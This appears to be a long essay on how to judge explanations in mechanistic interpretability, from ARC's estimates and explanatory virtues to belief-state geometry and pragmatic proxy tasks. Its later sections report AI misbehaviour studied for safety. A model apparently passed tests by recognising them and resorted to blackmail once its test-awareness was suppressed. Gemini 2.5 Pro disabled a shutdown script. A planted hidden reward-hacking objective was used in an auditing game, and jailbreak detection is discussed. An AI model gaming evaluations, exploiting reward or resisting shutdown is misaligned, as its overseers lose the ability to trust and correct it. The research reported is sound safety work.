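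These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs spend most of their running time on other steps, which the researchers expect they could speed up. The main limitation is that the networks have random weights, which are independent by design and so are the easiest case for a method that assumes independence by default. The results show that such estimates can be accurate, but they don't test whether an explanation can capture what a network has learned. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one using their method, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They think this may be because the method's accuracy is assured only for random weights.

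*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends ARC's methods to other random problems, including the permanents of random matrices. Trained networks are much harder. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but no full solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changed only the second set of weights. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, starting with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the eventual goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard."

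ARC's plan for trained networks is to watch the training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the intended steps:

1. Detect structure as training adds it to the network.
2. Turn this structure into an explanation that improves the estimate.
3. Estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

The reason for watching the training is that a finished network might be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. The second step is the least developed, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of it.

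Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes training could explain the patterns it produces. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

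### Explanations that nobody can read

A proof can be short, or an estimate accurate, even if no person can follow it. For example, a computer searching for short proofs might find one that relies on thousands of numerical coincidences. Under this view, that proof would score well as an explanation even though it would teach us very little.

So far, researchers have mostly written these proofs from explanations they already understood. Gross and colleagues did learn some things from the proofs. For instance, replacing the direct path with its average over all possible last numbers hardly changed the guarantee, which means the path must depend very little on the last number. But they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

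ARC accepts the objection. It expects most of the structure in networks to be too complex for people to understand in full, and wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use. Such an explanation could be as hard to understand as the network, so ARC doesn't need to assume Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the explanations inside networks. An explanation of this kind may be enough for someone who only wants to know how often a system will fail, but it wouldn't satisfy Kästner and Crook, who want people to understand how the system works.

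### Right for the wrong reason

Someone who thought that the copying network took its output from h2, the unit with no effect, would still estimate its average output correctly. A compact proof based on this belief would expose the mistake, because the weights show no connection from h2 to the output. The proof would have to use the worst case for h1, and the guaranteed accuracy would be zero.

ARC found an even simpler way to cheat, which is to write the network's average output into the explanation. The estimate would be perfect. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context and the rest. The explanation has to be fixed before someone picks a context at random and asks for the average output in that context. With enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long to count as an explanation.

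This standard rules out stating a single answer, but not the mistake about h2. The two units agree on every input, so they can't be distinguished in any context. ARC also requires the method to be mechanistic, presumably to exclude such mistakes, but that requirement is hard to apply without a definition of "mechanistic". The standard is an average over random contexts, whereas the contexts that matter most for safety may be rare or chosen by an opponent.

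The method also doesn't require checking that its explanation is true. Checking could multiply the computation needed by the number of weights in the network, which ARC considers impractical. ARC hopes instead to rely on a procedure that runs alongside training and produces good explanations on average. A bad explanation could make a dangerous network look safe when it is used for an estimate, whereas in a compact proof it would only weaken the guarantee.

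A network can also do well for the wrong reason, for example by giving answers that only look good to whoever checks them. ARC hopes that an explanation of why a network usually does well would reveal when it does well on a particular input for a different reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why networks do well at all.

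## Fourth view: compare explanations by several virtues, including general laws

A false account of a network's mechanism can still correctly estimate its average output, and some true accounts are too long to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that no single score is enough. They collect *explanatory virtues*, the qualities philosophers of science have used to compare theories, such as simplicity and success on new cases, and define most of them mathematically. They hold that each virtue makes an explanation more likely to be true. They use the virtues to rank only explanations that already meet their four conditions for being mechanistic.

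One reason given for this view is a dispute over how small networks do group arithmetic. Two teams had published explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other, and researchers had no agreed grounds for choosing between them.

### The virtues

Let E be an explanation, and let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the observations it should account for. P(x | E) is the probability that E assigns to x.

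- *Accuracy* is P(x | E), the fit to the data we already have.
- *Precision* is the average of log P(x | E) over the data we would expect if E were true. It is high when E rules out most of what could happen.
- *Co-explanation* is log P(x | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E). It measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time.
- *Unification* is the average co-explanation over the data we would expect if E were true.
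- *Fruitfulness* is P(x′ | E), where x′ is data that nobody had when they came up with E.
- *Simplicity* has three versions. *Parsimony* counts the entities in the explanation, *conciseness* is the length of its description in bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit raises log P(x | E) − k(E), where k(E) is a measure of complexity.
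- An explanation is *lawful* if it appeals to general laws or derives them.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these virtues. Suppose someone claims that two of a model's abilities depend on the same attention head, and that half of all training runs produce this head. Each ability should then appear in half of the runs, and the two should always appear together. Under this claim, the probability that a trained model has both abilities is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the abilities were independent. If we train a model and find both, the co-explanation is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit.

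The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is away with Hades. The myth is testable, because it predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, but we could replace any of its characters without changing that prediction. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change the seasons it predicts.

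A virtue can mislead when we consider it alone. For example, conspiracy theories often do very well on co-explanation, because a single hidden cause connects many odd facts. But they need extra assumptions to account for contrary evidence and the success of the cover-up, so they do badly on simplicity.

### A network that computes parity

Suppose a network has 10 binary inputs and outputs the *parity* of a certain subset of them, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. We have observed the network on 100 of the 1,024 possible input combinations. One explanation is a table of the 100 observed outputs. Another is the parity rule, with the subset specified by 10 bits, one for each input.

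| | Table of answers | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 100 observed inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Expected correct on the other 924 | 462 | 924 |
| Length in bits | 100 | 10 |
| Fit minus length | −100 | −10 |

The lengths don't include the list of which inputs we observed or the definition of parity. The last row uses the formula for being hard to vary, with length as the measure of complexity. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so log₂ P(x | E) is 0 and the result depends only on length.

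An empty explanation that treats every answer as a coin toss would also score −100, because it has no length but gives the 100 answers a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By this measure, the table is no better than no explanation. We could delete its entries one by one without changing the score, because each deletion would save one bit of length and lose one bit of fit. But if we added a single input to the rule's subset or removed one, the parity would change on exactly half of the 1,024 inputs, so the new rule would get about 50 of the observed answers wrong.

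In the example, a rule this short is very unlikely to fit 100 answers by coincidence, which is why a short explanation deserves some trust. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of 100 answers but only 2¹⁰ subsets, so the chance that any parity rule fits a random list is at most 1 in 2⁹⁰.

The three versions of simplicity can disagree. A table of all 1,024 correct answers takes 1,024 bits to write down, but its complexity is low because a short program containing the rule could print it. Parsimony depends on whether we count the rule as one entity or count each input it mentions. No general method can find the shortest program, so researchers usually have to settle for description length, though complexity may seem the best of the three.

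### How four methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their list to rate four methods of explaining networks. The table summarises their main reasons.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering: group similar inputs or activations and let a typical member stand for each group | Simplifies the model and makes testable predictions | Gives no causal steps, and may fail on unusual inputs |
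| Sparse autoencoders | Reward accuracy and sparsity, and use one dictionary for all activations in a layer | Some features hardly affect the output, so they are easy to vary. Researchers enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason |
| Circuits | Make testable predictions about interventions | Give no credit when related tasks share parts, and rarely cite laws about which circuits to expect |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal account to give a useful guarantee | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

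They found that methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general principles. They considered compact proofs promising because that method takes the most virtues into account.

These ratings are judgements by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who graded each method on a written three-level scale and didn't calculate the formulas for any published explanation. Both have also worked on methods they rate, Ayonrinde on a kind of sparse autoencoder and Jaburi on compact proofs. A method's rating is also weak evidence of whether a particular circuit or proof is any good.

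The framework doesn't settle how much each virtue should count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most, but they let researchers set the balance according to their purpose. Their formula for being hard to vary does give a bit of fit the same weight as a bit of complexity, but two explanations can still score almost the same. Suppose the parity network gives the wrong answer on 3 of the 100 observed inputs. We could list the exceptions, which adds about 17 bits of complexity, or say that the network errs 3% of the time, which loses about 19 bits of fit. The scores are nearly equal, although someone who cares about the network's failures would clearly prefer the list.

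*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that virtues can help decide which explanations to consider or find probable in advance, but points out that they don't always single out one explanation. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) tries to avoid the question of how to weigh virtues against each other by reducing several of them to conciseness. For example, a unifying theory either covers more cases or needs fewer assumptions. This leaves fewer virtues to weigh, but the comparison then depends almost entirely on how we measure length.

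### Description length in practice

Researchers usually measure the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's descriptions by counting active features, which is a form of parsimony. A larger dictionary can lower this count without simplifying anything. Suppose a typical activation vector can be described with 3 features from a dictionary of 1,000, or with 2 from a dictionary of a million. Naming a feature takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one. If each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the description takes 3 × 18 = 54 bits with the small dictionary and 2 × 28 = 56 bits with the large one, so the description with fewer features is slightly longer.

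Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024 that researchers choose between sparse autoencoders by description length as well as accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, this gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and makes the explanation unique. It also discourages unwanted *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. But these criteria don't ensure that the features affect the output, so a concise description of the activations could still be a poor account of what the network does with them.

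*Parameter decomposition* applies the same criterion to the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that splits a network's weights into a sum of components. It looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Suppose a weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and only one of the network's two inputs is ever active at a time. We can split the matrix into one that contains only the 2 and another that contains only the 3, so that each input needs just one of them. Because the components must add up to the original weights, the method leaves no unexplained remainder like the error nodes in an attribution graph. Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms in toy networks but had trouble scaling the method up. A successor from the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, handles slightly larger networks.

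Any measure of a rule's length depends on the language used to describe the rule. Suppose we define a subset's *quarity* as its parity on the 100 inputs we observed and the opposite of its parity on the other 924. The rule "output the quarity of this subset" fits all our data and is wrong about every remaining input. In ordinary language this rule is long, because we have to list the 100 inputs to define quarity. But in a language with a basic word for quarity, the rule takes 10 bits and parity needs the long definition. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem with invented colour words in the 1950s.

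Switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to translate between the two languages. This limit settles comparisons between very long descriptions, but a translation could easily take more than the 90 bits that separate our table from our rule. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* accepts that scientists can legitimately disagree about how complex a hypothesis is, and argues that the difference becomes clearer as evidence accumulates. For example, one more observation would refute quarity, and its defender would have to redefine the word, while parity would need no change. In interpretability, a dictionary of learned features is itself a language, and a circuit of five features looks short only if we don't count the bits it takes to describe the features.

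A short description can also be wrong about the mechanism. If the parity network had memorised all 1,024 answers, the rule would still be the shortest description of its behaviour, but it would misdescribe how the network works. Similarly, simplicity and accuracy both favoured the smaller circuit for indirect objects, and Wang and colleagues had to remove further heads to discover that it was incomplete. Accuracy can therefore correct for misleading simplicity only if the data include the results of interventions.

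Compression also doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

### A law that predicts what a network represents

*Evaluating Explanations* asks whether cataloguing a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. A law would let us predict what we will find in a network. One candidate comes from *computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems.

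The theory starts from the process that generates the training data. Suppose this is a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can't be certain which state it is in. The best she can do is give each state a probability, and these probabilities make up her *belief state*. We write it as a row of numbers η. When she sees a token x, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

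η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

For example, suppose a machine emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle she starts.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
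|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first and last rows show the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs. After 0, 1, the observer knows that the token after next will be 0. A recurrent network carries only its internal state from one token to the next, so it has to preserve this difference to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the claim that it also preserves the difference is a hypothesis, not a theorem.

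Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. When there are three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3 and used linear regression to read beliefs from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream. These beliefs formed the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. It collapsed to a point when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which activation.

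Mess3 is a weak test of the theory. Its beliefs are a linear function of its next-token probabilities, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Another process in Shai and colleagues' study provides better evidence. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

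A circuit describes what researchers found in a trained network, whereas this theory predicted a detailed pattern from the data alone, before anyone had looked for it. The theory also explains the pattern. The network distinguishes histories that give the same next token because the difference affects later tokens. The argument doesn't depend on a particular set of attention heads, and recurrent networks trained on the same processes also contain the pattern.

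As the copying network showed, a valid deduction isn't always an explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) repeats the classic example of a flagpole, whose height we can calculate from its shadow even though the shadow doesn't explain the height. Here the deduction runs from cause to effect, because the data shape the network during training. Working backwards from the network to the process behind the data might teach us something useful, but it wouldn't explain the data.

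### From the law to the mechanism

The theory doesn't imply that linear regression should be able to find the beliefs. A hand-built transformer solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear pattern reflects what training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues also had no evidence about how the network updates its beliefs, which a circuit would describe.

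Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, filled in part of this gap. Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, but a single attention layer can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. They worked out that, if each token contributes independently, the layer should start from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and add the correction that each earlier token would justify by itself.

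In Mess3, s is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The correction from a token n steps back should be multiplied by (1 − 3s)ⁿ. For s = 0.15, the factors for the last three tokens before the current one are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The attention weights in the trained transformer fell off at this rate.

If s is above 1/3, 1 − 3s is negative, and a token's contribution should alternate between positive and negative with distance. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head did worse on such data, and that adding a second head produced the predicted pattern, with the two heads contributing in opposite directions. So the theory explains why the network needs two heads, which a description of the finished circuit would not.

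The predictions were most accurate when the tokens gave a moderate amount of information about the hidden state. After attention, the feed-forward layer turns the approximate beliefs into nearly correct ones. The researchers have no formula for this step, and they don't know why training produces these circuits.

### From toy processes to language

In ordinary text, a predictor has to track many hidden variables. A joint belief about five variables with three values each takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about each take only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers keep separate beliefs, in directions at right angles, when the variables are independent. When the variables aren't independent, the transformers still start with separate beliefs, losing some information that they recover only gradually. Optimal prediction alone doesn't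 explain this bias toward separate beliefs.

Balcells and colleagues gave six open pretrained language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief, the language models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief.

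These results are less conclusive than the high R² makes them look. For three of the four families of processes, regression also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences without long-range structure. The interventions may have worked by changing the part of the belief that determines the next token, which should matter on any account. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well.

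Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions at a time. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and when it changed, it switched to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text encoded beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41, so most of this score doesn't depend on the ring. But the first transformer also arranged the eight directions partly in a ring. The true order fitted this arrangement best out of 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control.

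In each of these studies, the researchers chose the hidden process themselves, but nobody can write down the process that generates English. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet specify what the network would lose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states in a model trained on natural text. Prediction and intervention both supported that reading in only one group of features, and the paper calls the findings preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 uses curved surfaces to represent its beliefs about a series of numbers, and a linear method might not describe these surfaces adequately.

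Generalisations hold only under certain background conditions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that this limits how far any explanation can unify a system whose behaviour depends on context. The law about belief states assumes that the network predicts almost optimally and has enough capacity to represent the beliefs. Both assumptions are doubtful for a large model trained on natural text. For such a model, the theory suggests what kind of representation to look for but can't yet predict the details, as it did for Mess3.

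## Fifth view: judge an explanation by what can be done with it

On the fifth view, an explanation is good if it lets someone predict, change or debug a model better than they could without it. A theory that predicts belief states in small transformers, for example, doesn't yet help someone decide whether a chatbot is safe to release. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger writes that interpretability might let us predict, control and understand models. The fifth view measures understanding by how much it helps us predict and control them.

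Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. They had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and were disappointed with their own progress and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors, and backup components made ablations hard to interpret. But some very incomplete accounts of models had proved useful. The team concluded that researchers should judge even the most ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks.

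The post recommends which research to do but doesn't define explanation. Its authors say they don't much care whether their work still counts as mechanistic interpretability. Someone could follow their advice and still think that a good explanation is simply a true one, and that practical success is the best available check of its truth. The pure form of the fifth view goes further and holds that practical success is what makes an explanation good.

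### How to build a practical test

The test needs a task that has a known answer and that we can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as "find the harmful requests". It also needs a baseline, which is the best result someone can get without the explanation. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only when these fail.

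The team calls such a task a *proxy task* because it stands in for a goal that nobody can test yet, such as detecting deception in future models. A proxy can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that only checks whether a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss any lie the model doesn't announce.

It is hard to give both methods equal effort. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but it provides thousands of features without labelled examples. A simple classifier takes little compute but needs labelled examples of each new concept. Which method does better may depend on whether we count the compute used for training and whether we already know which concepts we are looking for.

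### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect requests for harmful information. Their baseline was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. They compared it with a probe that could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second probe to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

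They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some of the harmful requests contained *jailbreaks*, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test set had not appeared in training. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

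The researchers scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe, applied to the language model Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

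This is partly because the sparse autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned features. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect set of features would still have scored lower.

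The features did help the researchers find flaws in the training data. One of the best features at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this difference and others like it before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the sparse autoencoder had revealed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify such accidental patterns about as well.

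The linear probe also reads the model's activations, so its success doesn't count against looking inside networks. But we learn very little from the probe about how the model recognises a harmful request. Like h2 in the copying network, the direction the probe uses might have no effect on what the model does, and a test of prediction alone wouldn't reveal this.

### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested prediction and control together. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, and compared methods on detecting a concept in a text and on *steering*, which means making the model bring the concept into its answers. One concept was the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the methods steer by adding a multiple of a direction **w** to the activation vector **h** at each position:

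**h**′ = **h** + α**w**

The methods differ in how they find **w**. The simplest, *difference in means*, averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. With a sparse autoencoder, **w** is the direction of one of its features.

For each concept, the models answered 10 ordinary instructions at 14 strengths of steering. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For example, grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. The researchers chose the best strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

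| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

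Prompting was the best method for steering by a wide margin. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder's feature from labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. So a direction can be very good for prediction and nearly useless for control, and a researcher who judges explanations by their usefulness has to say which use they mean.

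The sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because of their labels. An automatic procedure wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues note that it tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features with a supervised method, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. Prompting probably still wins, since it was well ahead of LoRA in the original results. But a test like this measures the whole procedure, including the labels, so we can't tell from a poor score which part failed.

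Google DeepMind's team had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after its own results and similar ones from other groups. Smith and colleagues write that no single failure would have convinced them, since any one task might be a poor fit for the method. They were more concerned that clear successes were hard to find. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for.

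### Finding a planted objective

An *auditing game* tests this kind of exploration. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to discover it. Google DeepMind cites this as a practical task whose goal is understanding, because the answer is a fact about the model and the investigators have to find the right question themselves.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams tried to find an objective planted in a model. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even where those scores were known to be faulty. Three teams found it using sparse autoencoders, the model's behaviour and its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

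The teams that succeeded had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Searching text by meaning, which requires no explanation of the network, was also a strong baseline. And a planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, because the investigators know there is something to find.

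### An assessment before release

Interpretability researchers have also contributed to decisions about commercial models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

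The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not do better. Nanda's team takes this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. Nobody knew in detail how the model recognised a test, but the intervention showed that the 0% could not be trusted.

The 8% is harder to interpret. Subtracting a direction might cause misbehaviour for reasons other than removing the model's awareness of being tested, and the team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The chosen direction led the model to blackmail, but several others that also stopped it from mentioning that it was being tested did not. The researchers could not simply pick the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, because the rate would then reflect their choice. We would need to know more about what the direction does to tell whether 8% is close to how the model behaves outside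 tests.

### Different people need different explanations

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind, as with Adam and the apple, and on what kind of factor she counts as relevant. On his account, an explanation can be good only as an answer to a particular question.

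For example, researchers at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had learned that the computer would shut down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

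An engineer who wants the model to leave the script alone needs no further explanation. An auditor wants to know whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The result is evidence that it wasn't, since a model with that goal would presumably have resisted the clearer instruction too, but the experiment covers only one set-up. A scientist may want to know how the network weighs conflicting instructions, which the experiment doesn't address. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, the engineer's explanation isn't mechanistic, because it refers to nothing inside the network.

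In a well-known objection to van Fraassen's account, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that if the questioner may count anything as relevant, almost any truth can explain any other. The same problem arose when researchers allowed any alignment map between a network and an algorithm. An audience's interests can determine which question we should answer, but not whether the answer is true. Josh Batson of Anthropic similarly said in an interview with Lawfare that people want explanations that make sense to them, which need not be causally correct, whereas interpretability researchers prioritize getting the mechanism right.

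The philosopher David Watson argued in 2022 that researchers focus too much on explanations as finished products and too little on the process of explaining. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that a language model should explain itself in conversation, learning what the user knows and adapting to it. This could help people who would never read a circuit diagram. It is much less suitable for an auditor who suspects the model of deception, because a model that knows what she believes can mislead her more easily. A model's account of itself can also be inaccurate, as when Claude's description of how it added two numbers did not match its attribution graph.

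### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most where behaviour alone can't distinguish two hypotheses, for instance that a model is or isn't scheming against its developers.

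His other argument is that future systems will probably be very different from today's, and if we don't know why a method works, we can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding might let us predict the failure. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that people designed and built neural networks, which are closed and deterministic systems, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things. Biologists haven't given up, and he thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious.

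In a reply posted under Gao's essay, a commenter questions whether the goal is coherent. Models contain more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. A weaker goal is that someone could answer any particular question, given enough time, but to be certain of an answer she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which would require the rest of the detail. If a fairly reliable answer is enough, it is unclear how the goal differs from the pragmatic approach.

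A stronger reply for the ambitious side is that a detector becomes less useful the more developers rely on it to decide how to train a model. Such training rewards the model for avoiding detection, whether or not it has stopped misbehaving. Someone who understood how the behaviour arises could correct the cause instead, and might notice if the model began to hide the behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about how comparisons with baselines affect research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that simpler methods don't, so what survives the comparison is whatever improved the score, which may not be what produced understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly agrees, accepting that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research. It says that some of the field should pursue such research, and reports that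 its own team disagrees about how much to do. But it also says that researchers probably do too much of it already because they enjoy it, and suggests reviewing an unproductive line of work after about two weeks. A critic replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for.

### Useful accounts that are false

The most direct objection to the fifth view is that a false account can be useful until conditions change. Suppose Smith and colleagues had not noticed that harmless and harmful requests in their data differed in their use of question marks, and someone had proposed that the model judges a request harmless if it contains one. This account would have made perfect predictions on prompts where every harmless request was a question, but it would have failed as soon as someone phrased a request for help with a crime as a question.

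A pragmatist can answer that the test was too easy and that a better one would change the conditions. Smith and colleagues tested the linear probe on new datasets and jailbreaks, and it passed. But researchers can only test changes they have thought of. An attacker will look for others, and nobody can yet run the test on a future model. Google DeepMind's team accepts that its tasks are only proxies for the real goal and recommends repeatedly asking how the two might diverge.

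Even a correct explanation of a mechanism may not carry over to new conditions. Gao and colleagues' account of how a small model closes brackets may be right in every detail and still not apply to a larger model that closes them differently. We can apply an explanation to new conditions only if we also know which parts of the mechanism will stay the same.

### What each side would count as progress

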